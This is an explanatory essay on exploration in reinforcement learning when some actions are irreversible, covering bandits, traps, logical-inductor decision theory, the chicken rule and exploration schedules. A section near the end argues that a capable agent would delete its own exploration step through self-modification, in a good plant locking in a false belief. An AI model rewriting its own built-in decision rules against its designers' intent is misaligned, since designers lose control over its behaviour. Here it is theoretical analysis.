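# Exploration when some actions are catastrophic: what forced trial costs and what can replace it

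## What exploration is for and what makes a mistake catastrophic

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. The learner, or agent, may be a program that plays chess, steers a robot or sets the temperatures in a factory. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The agent isn't told which action would have been best, so it has to explore, which means trying different actions, including some that look worse than what it already does.

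The action an agent would learn most from is often not the one that yields the most reward now, so exploring means giving up some reward. In most of the theory this loss is temporary, and better choices later make up for it many times over. But in a chemical plant or an operating theatre, one bad trial may do damage that no later choice can make up for.

### Policies, values and Markov decision processes

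The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each action in each state. A state describes the agent's current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

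A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Comparing two policies takes more than a look at the next reward, because an action with a pleasant immediate result can lead somewhere bad. The value of a policy π from a state s is therefore the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

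The discount factor γ is a number below 1, usually close to it, that makes distant rewards count for less. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no state can have a value above 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action once and follows the policy afterwards.

An agent that knew all the probabilities and rewards could compute these values and would not need to explore. A learning agent has only estimates of them, which it revises as it receives rewards. In the simplest case, its estimate for an action is the average of the rewards that have followed that action so far.

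### Why a wrong low estimate can last

The evidence behind those estimates comes only from the actions taken. The textbook example is a gambler facing a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout. Each round, the gambler plays one machine and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. Chen and colleagues call this by its usual name, bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit".

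Under bandit feedback, an agent that overestimates an action's reward takes the action, collects less than it expected and lowers its estimate. If the agent underestimates the reward, it avoids the action and so receives no reward that could raise the estimate. This kind of underestimate, called false pessimism, can therefore persist.

Suppose an agent chooses, round after round, between a 5-dollar note and a 10-dollar note, and suppose it wrongly expects the 10 to be worth nothing. It takes the 5 and receives 5 dollars, exactly as it predicted. A thousand rounds later it has 5,000 dollars, a perfect record of predictions about the action it took, and the same wrong belief about the other one. Nothing in its experience hints at a mistake. (The puzzle comes from work on agents that reason about their own choices, where the false belief can have a valid proof behind it.)

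Bad luck can cause the problem as well as a bad starting belief. A drug that helps seven patients in ten has a 9% chance of failing for the first two who receive it. A doctor who always prescribes the drug with the best record so far will then switch to a rival that helps four in ten, and will never find out that the first drug is better.

### Forced exploration when mistakes are cheap

The simplest remedy is forced exploration, a rule that makes an agent take each available action with some probability, or some number of times, whatever it believes about the action. One example is the epsilon-greedy rule, which uses a number epsilon (ε) between 0 and 1. The agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

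With ε at 0.1, the agent with the two notes picks at random in one round out of ten, and half of those picks are the 10-dollar note. It therefore takes twenty rounds on average to try the 10 for the first time. Its estimate for that note then jumps from 0 to 10, which corrects the false belief, and the 10 becomes its normal choice from the next round on. Before the correction, the agent loses 5 dollars in almost every round. Afterwards, it still picks the 5 at random in one round out of twenty and forgoes 5 dollars each time, an average loss of 25 cents a round.

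The usual measure of such losses is regret, the reward a learner loses, compared with a reference policy, while it is learning. For the slot machines the reference is to play the best machine every time, and Chen and colleagues write the regret after T rounds as

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_a \Delta(a)\,N_T(a),$$

where Δ(a) is the gap between the best machine's average payout and that of machine a, and N_T(a) counts how often the learner played a. A good learner keeps the total growing more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε fails that test, as the 25 cents a round show, and designers often let ε shrink over time.

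More refined rules direct their trials better, but many still begin by trying everything. The upper confidence bound algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an action is tried more often. It is infinite for an untried action, so the algorithm tries every action once first. For a fixed number of actions, its expected regret then grows only about as fast as the square root of T.

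That guarantee depends on two features of the set-up. Average payouts lie between 0 and 1, so one bad pull loses at most 1 in expected reward, and the same machines are available, unchanged, in the next round. When both conditions hold, a bad pull loses little and gives the agent information it can use forever, so it makes sense to try every action.

### Catastrophes, traps and ergodic environments

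A catastrophe is a harm that no later behaviour can repair or make up for. This definition follows Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), who observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later. The size of the harm does not matter, so a serious error in treating one patient counts, but a very expensive mistake does not if the agent can earn back the loss.

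In an MDP, a catastrophe is often a trap, a set of states that the agent can enter but not leave, and from which it can no longer reach good outcomes. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study environments that can split into regions with no way back. Their everyday examples are a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that takes a risky route and damages its own components. An irreversible step can also lead to a better region than the one the agent left, so an agent that refuses every such step gives up the chance to reach one.

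Even a small chance of a trap can make the option that is better on a single trial worse when the agent repeats it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

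In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Such an environment has no traps, so every mistake is recoverable and "there is no such thing as real danger".

The terminology varies. Yu and Heidt call an MDP with this kind of way back "communicating", while Baumann and colleagues quote a stricter textbook definition of "ergodic", under which every fixed deterministic policy must keep returning to every state. For example, if two rooms are joined by an open door, an agent whose policy is never to move stays in the room where it started. The environment therefore doesn't meet the strict definition, even though the agent could walk through the door at any time. The looser sense is the useful one for questions of danger because it requires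 only that a way back exists.

Whether an environment counts as ergodic also depends on what the modeller includes in the states. Suppose an agent chooses treatments for a stream of patients, and the state is the current patient's condition. If a patient dies, the next one arrives and the agent continues. Every state in this model may well be reachable from every other, even though the death is irreparable. A proof that the agent can always return to a good state therefore rules out irreparable harm only if the states record that harm.

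### Assumptions that make every error recoverable

Most of the theory of learning by trial and error excludes catastrophe at the outset. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, name the usual ways of doing so:

- The agent's actions do not affect the situations it meets later. The slot machines are like this, since a bad pull costs one round and the next round offers the same choice.
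- No action has irreversible effects. In an ergodic environment a blunder costs whatever the agent loses on its way back.
- The environment resets at the start of each episode, as a board game does. The agent can ruin a game but never the one after it.

Any of these conditions, together with bounded rewards, limits how much reward an algorithm can lose in a single trial, so it can try every behaviour and make up the lost reward over time.

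A less obvious route to the same result is to change what the agent's performance is measured against. If the reference is what a good policy would have earned from the very beginning, an agent that falls into a trap accumulates regret at every later step. If the comparison instead restarts from wherever the agent is, its regret from then on is zero, because the best available policy inside the trap does just as badly. Asymptotic optimality, the guarantee that an agent eventually acts as well as is possible from wherever it then is, uses this second comparison. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap is therefore acting optimally by this standard.

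These assumptions are reasonable in many places, since games and simulators do restart. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that one could train an agent entirely in a laboratory where one of the assumptions holds, but they argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations once it is at work outside. This is a prediction, not a theorem, but it seems hard to dispute for anything that operates in the open world. Cohen and colleagues add that some false assumptions do more damage than others. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse with another kind. But one designed for an ergodic environment takes no account of catastrophic failure, so it risks such failure in an environment with traps.

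### A plant controller with one untried setting

Without such an assumption or outside information, trial and error cannot guarantee a good result. In their work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. Any rule the agent follows has a substantial chance of ending in Hell in at least one version of the problem.

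Adding a familiar option to this problem gives a small test case for exploration methods. A controller runs a plant with two settings. Setting A is familiar and yields 0.5 per step. Nobody has tried setting B, which yields either 1 or 0 per step forever, depending on a fact about the plant that the controller does not know. The first use of B is irreversible in both cases. In a good plant, it starts a more productive reaction that sustains itself. In a bad plant, it cracks the reaction vessel, and neither setting produces anything afterward.

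A controller in a good plant will run setting A indefinitely if it is convinced that setting B would crack the vessel. This is false pessimism. Forced exploration would correct the belief, but the same rule would destroy the vessel in a bad plant. Running A for longer cannot show which kind of plant the controller is in, because A yields a reward of 0.5 per step in both.

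## Forced exploration in agents that reason about their own actions

The plant controller lacks a fact about the outside world that it cannot learn by reasoning alone. In the puzzle of the 5- and 10-dollar notes, the agent is a computer program with access to its own source code and a full description of its situation. It lacks only the time to work out everything that follows from them. False pessimism can still arise, because the agent has to judge what would happen if it took an action that it will not take.

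### A market that sets probabilities

A program's output, like the millionth digit of π, is determined by logic. An agent can work it out without observing anything, but the calculation may take longer than the agent has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements before they are proved or disproved.

The method works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell the shares, while a slow process of deduction produces theorems that settle their bets. A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets prices no efficient trader can exploit, which roughly means that no trading program can make unlimited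 profits if it runs in a reasonable time and risks a limited amount of money.

That one requirement gives the prices many good properties. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents, because a trader could profit forever from a price that stayed too high or too low. An agent can also use the market to predict its own behavior, since the market prices "this program outputs 10" like any other statement.

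### The formal 5-and-10 agent

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, used such a market to state the puzzle of the two notes exactly. On each day n the agent's action A_n is either 5 or 10, and its utility U_n, the score it tries to maximise, is A_n/10. It follows this rule:

$$A_n=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=5)>\mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=10)\\ 10 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

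The two expectations are the market's forecasts of the utility, each conditional on the agent taking the named action. The correct forecasts are 0.5 and 1, so ideally the agent would learn to take 10. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors the agent ends up taking 5 forever.

His construction gives one trader most of the money at the start. This trader spends it all on conditional bets, which count only if their condition comes true. It bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and 0 if the agent takes 10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because the bet about 5 was accurate and the bet about 10 is void when the agent does not take 10. It can repeat the same bets the next day.

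A void bet costs nothing, as we can see by building one out of ordinary shares. Suppose market prices imply a 60% chance of a good result if the agent takes 10, and a trader thinks this is too high. The trader sells one share of "the agent takes 10 and the result is good" and buys 0.6 shares of "the agent takes 10". At these prices, the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If the agent takes 10, the trader gains 60 cents if the result is bad and loses 40 cents if it is good. If the agent takes 5, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

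A forecast about an action that the agent never takes can stay wrong forever, despite the ban on exploitable prices, because no trader can profit from correcting it. A trader that knows the true value of the 10 can bet against the wealthy trader, but both bets are void if the agent never takes the 10, so the informed trader earns nothing.

This is a worst-case result. Garrabrant proved that some logical inductors lock the agent into taking 5, but not how many do. William_S, a commenter on the post, asked whether the wealthy trader is representative of the difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to assume an adversary with enough money. He expects the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but calls that a difficult question.

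### The exploration clause

Garrabrant's candidate fix puts two lines in front of the comparison. It uses a small number ε, as the epsilon-greedy rule does:

$$A_n=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)<\varepsilon\\ 10 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n=10)<\varepsilon\\ 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=5)>\mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=10)\\ 10 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent first checks the market's probability that it will take 5. If this is below ε, it takes 5 regardless of the forecasts. Otherwise it checks the probability that it will take 10, and takes 10 if that is below ε. It compares the forecasts only if both probabilities are at least ε.

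The clause limits how long the wealthy trader can keep the agent from taking 10. While the agent keeps taking 5, the price of "the agent takes 10" falls. Once the price drops below ε, the agent takes 10, and bets about 10 are settled. The utility is 1, so the trader, which had bet on 0, loses money. This repeats until the trader can no longer hold the forecast down. From then on the agent takes 10 because it expects more utility from 10, though the clause occasionally makes it take 5. Garrabrant's result is that the agent converges to taking 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

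The agent can do this without a source of randomness. In a 2020 talk, *What Would I Do? Self-prediction in Simple Algorithms*, Garrabrant explained how a program can get the effect of randomness by predicting its own output and then doing the opposite. If the exploration days followed a pattern, traders would spot it and buy shares of "the agent takes 10" for those days. The price would rise above ε, and the exploration clause would not apply. If the agent never explored, the price would fall below ε and the clause would apply. The only stable outcome is for the agent to take the neglected action about a fraction ε of the time, on days the traders cannot predict.

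### Why the action has to happen

In each of those trials, the agent actually takes the action. It would be much safer if the market only had to treat each action as possible, and William_S proposed a way to do this. Before each decision, new traders would enter the market with enough money to keep the probability of every action at ε or higher. The agent would then begin each decision assuming that it might take any action, without being forced to take one. This was meant to make the problematic trader lose its wealth.

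Eisenstat answered that the trader would not lose anything, because its contracts are void unless the agent takes the action, whatever probability the market gave the action beforehand. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the action. Ben Pace raised a similar point after Garrabrant's talk, calling it a shame that accurate beliefs should depend on an edge case that the agent only pretends it will sometimes carry out. Garrabrant agreed that the rule was awful but said the agent was not pretending: "It will in fact do them with probability ε."

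Part of the confusion, I think it is fair to say, comes from the clause doing two jobs at once.

Forced exploration keeps each action's probability above zero, so that the market can compute a forecast conditional on it, and produces the trials that settle the bets. Assuming that an action is possible also lets the market compute a forecast, but it produces no trials, and the forecast is not very reliable. The market computes the forecast by dividing the joint probability of the action and the outcome by the probability of the action, so small errors matter more when the action is unlikely. If the agent takes 10 with probability 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the probability of "takes 10 and gets a good result" shifts the forecast by 50 percentage points. The blog post *Musings on Exploration* makes the general point that conditional estimates become less trustworthy as their conditions become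 less likely.

### When a forced trial gives the wrong answer

Garrabrant sees an obvious drawback in the clause, since taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. He thinks a larger problem is that the agent can now take an action either because it expects that action to turn out best or because the clause applied, and the results may differ between the two cases.

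His example changes the utility to

$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\,\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)}{1000}.$$

The agent still gains a little by taking 10, but it gains far more if the market predicts that it will take 5. With ε at 0.01, an agent that nearly always takes 5 gets about 0.104 a day, and one that nearly always takes 10 gets about 0.011. Exploration nevertheless teaches the agent to take 10. The market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whether the agent takes 5 or 10 that day, and 10 earns 0.005 more on every trial. As the agent comes to take 10, the market learns to predict this, and the agent loses the large reward.

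In a problem called Troll Bridge, the same weakness makes an agent persistently underestimate a safe action. The agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of 0, exactly when the agent crosses as an exploration step. If the agent starts with a low estimate for crossing, it crosses only to explore, and each trial confirms the estimate, even though a deliberate crossing would have been safe. *Musings on Exploration* considers this an unfair test, because the troll targets the ability to run randomised trials, and one can design a similar troll for most learning algorithms. That seems right as a defence of exploration in general, but it doesn't help an agent whose trials do differ from its deliberate choices.

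### The chicken rule

Older work on the two notes used agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities. These agents work in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. An agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes this action, the utility is u", and takes the action with the highest proven utility. This causes a problem because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the system proves that the agent does not take 10, it can also prove that taking 10 yields 0, or a million.

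Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can lead the agent to take 5. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents follow.) Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes 5. Then there is a proof that it does not take 10, and hence a proof that taking 10 yields 0. If the agent finds that proof before the correct one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes 5. The agent's proof system can carry out this argument, so it proves the statement "if there is a proof that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves a statement of this form also proves its conclusion. The system therefore proves that the agent takes 5, and the agent does so. The argument requires the agent to know enough about its own search order to be sure which proof it would find first.

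Benson-Tilsen credits Vladimir Nesov with the remedy, known as the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing utilities, the agent checks, for each action, whether the system proves that the agent will not take it. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately.

In a sound system, one that proves only true statements, this rule never fires, though it resembles the exploration clause. If the system proved that the agent will not take the 10, the agent would take it and the proved statement would be false, so no such proof exists. Vladimir Slepnev's 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses the same reasoning to exclude false forecasts. In the example of the notes, the system proves that taking the 10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would follow that the agent does not take the 10, which the system cannot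 prove.

The agent ends up with the correct forecast for each action without trying any of them. If a third action were to burn both notes, the agent would prove that this yields nothing and would never do it. This requires an idealised agent that can always find out whether a proof exists. The rule also deliberately keeps the agent from proving in advance what it will not do.

Benson-Tilsen also proved that, for the simple agents he studied, only this strategy or a close equivalent guarantees the best action. In the equivalent, the agent first searches for a proof that each action leads to the best conceivable outcome. An empty proof about an untaken action then makes that action look excellent instead of worthless, so the agent takes it, and the same contradiction follows.

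### Why the chicken rule does not work for learned beliefs

The chicken rule removes false forecasts, but the true ones come from the description of the world. In the example from Slepnev's post, the system can derive the utility of each action from the universe's source code without examining the agent. An agent that learns from experience has no such source code, so removing its false belief about an untried action would not give it a correct one.

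The argument that the rule never fires also depends on proof. A sound system cannot prove that the agent will avoid an action that it then takes, but a market can give an action a probability of half a percent and the agent can still take it without contradiction. So the exploration clause can fire, and it has to fire to settle any bets. Benson-Tilsen considered a version closer to the chicken rule, in which the agent takes any action whose probability is exactly zero. He warned that, in the framework he had in mind, this might only make the probability infinitely small, which would be useless as a source of trials.

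An agent that can deduce the consequences of its actions can do without trials, even if it uses a market. Eisenstat points out that a logical inductor would handle the formal 5-and-10 agent correctly if it gave probability 1 to everything already proven and kept its prices consistent with elementary logic. He describes the example as an illustration. The cases of real interest are those where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to, at least with the computing power it has, and must generalise from experience. The plant controller could skip the trial if it had a design document from which it could deduce whether setting B cracks the vessel. Without such a document, the chicken rule gives the controller nothing to reason from.

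### Would an agent remove its exploration step?

*Musings on Exploration* makes this main argument against exploration steps: "Infinite exploration, when the environment contains irreversible traps, guarantees catastrophe." The post gives three examples of actions an agent should not try: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. An agent with the exploration clause would eventually take each of these actions if it had the option often enough. It would do so because the action had become unlikely, and better reasons for avoiding an action make it even more unlikely.

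The post's author also expects that a capable agent would delete its exploration step once it could modify itself. The argument uses AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses whatever maximises expected utility. By AIXI's own probabilities, its normal policy has a higher expected utility than the same policy with forced exploration added, so it would remove the exploration if given the choice. The author thinks agents should explore only when they expect the information to be worth the temporary loss and do not expect a trap.

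This argument needs an extra step for logical-inductor agents. AIXI adds up utility over time, so it can represent the loss from a trap. Garrabrant's agent gets a separate utility for each day and chooses only for that day. The author acknowledges that traps cannot be analysed in that setting and concludes that the setting should change.

One commenter replied that most of the exploration an agent learns from happens outside its own lifetime. The agents A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on form a series with increasing computing power, and later agents can learn from what happened when simpler ones explored. In the commenter's example, an agent with a brain of size 10^999 faces a choice between 5 and 10, and an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 that faces the same choice simulates it to see how the choice affects the utility. Each agent still has some chance of exploring with irreversible results, but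 few will.

The author found this interesting but answered that it would not make the agent explore any less. In the standard formulation the exploration steps go on forever, and learning from simpler agents only means that the agent learns sooner than one might think. The approach also works better for the two notes than for a plant. A simpler agent in a simulation can take 10 at no risk to anyone, and the simulation is exact because the problem is pure calculation. If the simpler agents are earlier versions of the controller running the same plant, any damage they do to the vessel remains for later versions.

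Another commenter doubted that an agent would delete the step. If exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this, it has a reason to keep exploring. The commenter's strongest example is the chicken rule. An agent could see that it needs the rule to reason about alternative actions, and the rule never actually makes it do anything. Benson-Tilsen had left open whether an agent would delete the chicken rule, and this is a plausible reason to think it would not. The commenter thought much the same might apply to exploration, but warned that the analogy could fail because Löb's theorem no longer holds when "provable" is replaced by "has a probability of at least 95%".

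The analogy already looks weak, because an agent loses nothing by keeping a rule that never fires, while keeping the exploration clause means accepting real trials. The agent judges whether those trials are worthwhile using the same beliefs about the actions that exploration is supposed to correct. A controller convinced that setting B cracks the vessel expects a large loss and no benefit from trying it, so it will delete the clause if it can. It will do this both in a bad plant, where deletion saves the vessel, and in a good one, where deletion makes its false belief permanent.

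### Density-zero exploration

Designers can at least make forced trials rarer by shrinking ε over time. Under density-zero exploration, the fraction of days on which the agent explores falls towards zero.

However, the chance of exploring must not shrink too fast. If it is 1/2^n on day n, the chances add up to 1, so the agent can expect only one trial in total, and a wealthy trader can easily afford the loss. If the chance is 1/n, the total grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 7 trials in the first thousand days and 14 in the first million, so a trader that bets against a good action every day will eventually run out of money.

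But a trader can bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when the chances of exploration are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. A reply under the transcript of Garrabrant's talk describes an even more effective version that uses days much further apart. One trader keeps the forecast for the good action low, and another keeps the action's probability just above the threshold, so the exploration clause never applies on those days. The traders can lose only a limited amount in total because the probabilities they have to maintain are so small. The same trick works against any exploration schedule that shrinks to zero at a rate the traders can compute quickly.

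The solution is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. One way is to give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. The agent then adds p(X)/k to its chance of exploring on the kth day in X. The chances of exploring on the days in any one set add up to infinity, so a trader that keeps betting against a good action on those days goes broke. The chance of exploring on a given day still falls towards zero over time.

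If actions have only short-term effects, the average loss per day from exploring on this schedule shrinks to zero. The schedule does not help with an action that destroys all value the first time the agent takes it. The agent must never take such an action, but the traders' bets about it stay void unless the agent keeps taking it. A plant controller on this schedule would explore less and less often, but it would still be certain to use setting B eventually, and in a bad plant the first use cracks the vessel.

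## How exploration schedules trade survival against learning

A controller that is certain to crack the vessel eventually may still run the plant safely for as long as it is needed. How long the vessel lasts depends on the exploration schedule, which sets the probability ε of a random choice at each step t. The plant controller predicts that setting B will be ruinous, so it uses B only when the schedule makes it choose at random. It then picks A or B with equal probability, so it uses B at step t with probability ε/2. In a bad plant the first use of B cracks the vessel, so the chance that the vessel is still intact equals the chance that the controller has not yet used B.

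### Three schedules for one fatal trial

With a constant ε of 0.01, the controller avoids B with probability 0.995 on each step. Its chance of avoiding B for 1,000 steps is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.0067. About half of controllers on this schedule crack the vessel within 139 steps.

If ε shrinks as 1/t, the chance of using B at step t is 1/(2t), and the chance of avoiding it for n steps is

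$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{2t}\right)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

That is about 0.0056 after 10,000 steps. The chance halves each time the plant's running time quadruples, so it still tends to zero.

If ε shrinks as 1/t², the product converges to about 0.358 instead of zero, so more than a third of bad plants survive forever. Nearly all the danger comes at the start. Half of the controllers use B on the first step, where ε is 1, and about 95% of those that avoid B for the first ten steps never use it.

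This safety limits learning. If B is harmless and the controller can switch back to A after each trial, the average number of trials of B over an infinite run is half of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 0.82. More than a third of the controllers never try B, so they keep their false belief about it.

| ε at step t | B untried after 100 steps | after 1,000 steps | after 10,000 steps | forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
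| 0.01 | 61% | 0.67% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/t | 5.6% | 1.8% | 0.56% | 0 |
| 1/t² | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Over the first 100 steps, the constant schedule is the safest of the three because the other two begin with a completely random choice. A designer can avoid that by starting the 1/t² schedule later, at 1/101² instead of 1. The vessel in a bad plant then has a 99.5% chance of surviving forever, but a controller in a good plant has only a 0.5% chance of ever learning that the plant is good.

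### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The sum of the chances of using B over all steps grows without limit for the constant and 1/t schedules, but converges to 0.82 for 1/t². By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, if the chances of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen.

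The second lemma requires the choices at different steps to be independent. If a single coin toss decides whether the controller uses B on every step or on none, the probability of using B is 1/2 at each step and these probabilities sum to infinity, but half the time the controller never uses B.

If B is catastrophic, the controller survives only if it never tries B. S is the sum, over all steps, of the chance of trying B. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance of never trying B is at most e^(−S). If S is infinite, the probability of survival is zero. If S is finite and no single step makes B certain, the probability of survival is positive. So if trials are random and independent, and no step makes B certain, a designer cannot guarantee that the controller tries B once or twice and then stops. Either there is some chance that it never tries B, or it is certain to try a harmless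 B infinitely often.

### Schedules that guarantee learning

Standard guarantees for learning algorithms require a schedule with infinitely many exploratory trials. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that a common type of learner finds the best policy if it takes each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and if its probability of choosing the action with the highest estimate approaches 1. Setting ε to c/n meets both conditions, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The learner needs infinitely many trials because its update rule, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, changes an action's estimate only when the learner takes that action.

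A small c delays failure. With c at 0.5, a bad plant has about an 8% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, compared with 0.56% under the plain 1/t schedule, but the chance of survival still tends to zero as the number of steps grows. The proof does not cover the plant in any case, because Singh and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other.

They also point out that this type of learner accounts for losses from its own exploration. In their three-state example, one action is best for an agent that never explores, but it leads to a state where a random step causes a large loss. If half of the agent's steps are exploratory, the other action is better. The learner discovers this from experience and tends to avoid states where exploring is dangerous. But it has to take some bad steps before it can learn how harmful they are, and the plant controller can take only one.

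The other common guarantee concerns regret. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) prove that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks like 1/t. They build on a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins that no algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. A good learner must therefore keep trying the worse machines forever, though ever more rarely, and a 1/t² schedule explores too rarely to do that.

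The constants in the theorem make exploration much more dangerous for the plant than the plain 1/t schedule does. The formula used by Auer and colleagues depends on the number of machines and on the gap between the best and the second best. For two settings whose rewards differ by 0.5, it keeps ε at 1 for at least the first 40 steps, so the controller chooses between them at random each time. The chance that it never picks B in those 40 steps is less than one in a trillion.

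Faster learning can require even more exploration. *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning* (2021) analyses exploration schedules of the form 1/t^p for learners that predict rewards with a neural network. Any p up to 1 gives enough trials, but the bound on the error shrinks fastest when p is 1/3. With that schedule, a bad plant has less than a one in ten million chance of surviving its first 100 steps.

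All of this is sensible when a bad trial loses a little reward, but it guarantees disaster when some trials are fatal. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes that algorithms with low regret in a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they come across, if regret is defined so that earlier mistakes don't count against them.

### Heaven or Hell

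Without further assumptions, even a cleverer rule than a fixed schedule cannot avoid this trade-off, as the Heaven or Hell problem shows with two unlabelled actions. Plaut and colleagues explain that the agent cannot neglect an unexplored action because it could lead to paradise, but cannot risk trying it because it could lead to disaster.

An earlier version of the problem appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent's first output decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and a second environment swaps the effects of the two outputs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calculates the regret. After m steps, an agent that always opens with the same action has a regret of 0 in one environment and m in the other. Choosing the first action with a fair coin makes the expected regret m/2 in both. No rule has a lower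 worst-case regret, and it still grows in proportion to m, so by the usual standard the agent has not learned.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* also defends the agent on the grounds that it made only one wrong decision, and with too little information, so counting one error seems fairer than counting m lost rewards. This is a reasonable way to grade the agent, but it is less useful to the owner of a cracked vessel, who loses the rewards under either count.

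### The two-worlds argument

The same reasoning shows that there is a limit on how well the plant's controller can do, even though the controller, unlike the agent facing Heaven or Hell, has a safe option as well as a gamble.

Under any policy, the probability p that the controller ever uses B is the same in a good plant as in a bad one. The policy may use random exploration, a market or any other method, and it may take the whole history into account. Until the controller first uses B, it receives a reward of 0.5 on every step in both plants, so its history is the same in both. It therefore has the same probability of using B on step 1 in both plants and, as long as it has not used B, the same probability on each later step. This means the probability that it first uses B on any given step is also the same in both plants, and p is the sum of these probabilities over all steps.

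The vessel in the bad plant survives with probability 1 − p, which is also the probability that the controller in the good plant never learns how good B is. Any change that makes the vessel safer in the bad plant therefore raises, by the same amount, the probability that the controller in the good plant will stay wrongly pessimistic about B forever.

The average loss per step follows, if we ignore the delay before the first use:

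- In the bad plant the best policy is to use A forever, for 0.5 per step. A controller that uses B gets 0 instead, so its expected loss is 0.5p.
- In the good plant the best policy is to use B at once, for 1 per step. A controller that never uses B gets 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.5(1 − p).

The two losses always add up to 0.5, so the larger one is at least 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only when p is 1/2. A controller on the constant or 1/t schedule has a p of 1 and loses 0.5 per step in the bad plant. One that never explores loses the same amount in the good plant. The 1/t² schedule gives a p of about 0.64, with losses of 0.32 in the bad plant and 0.18 in the good one.

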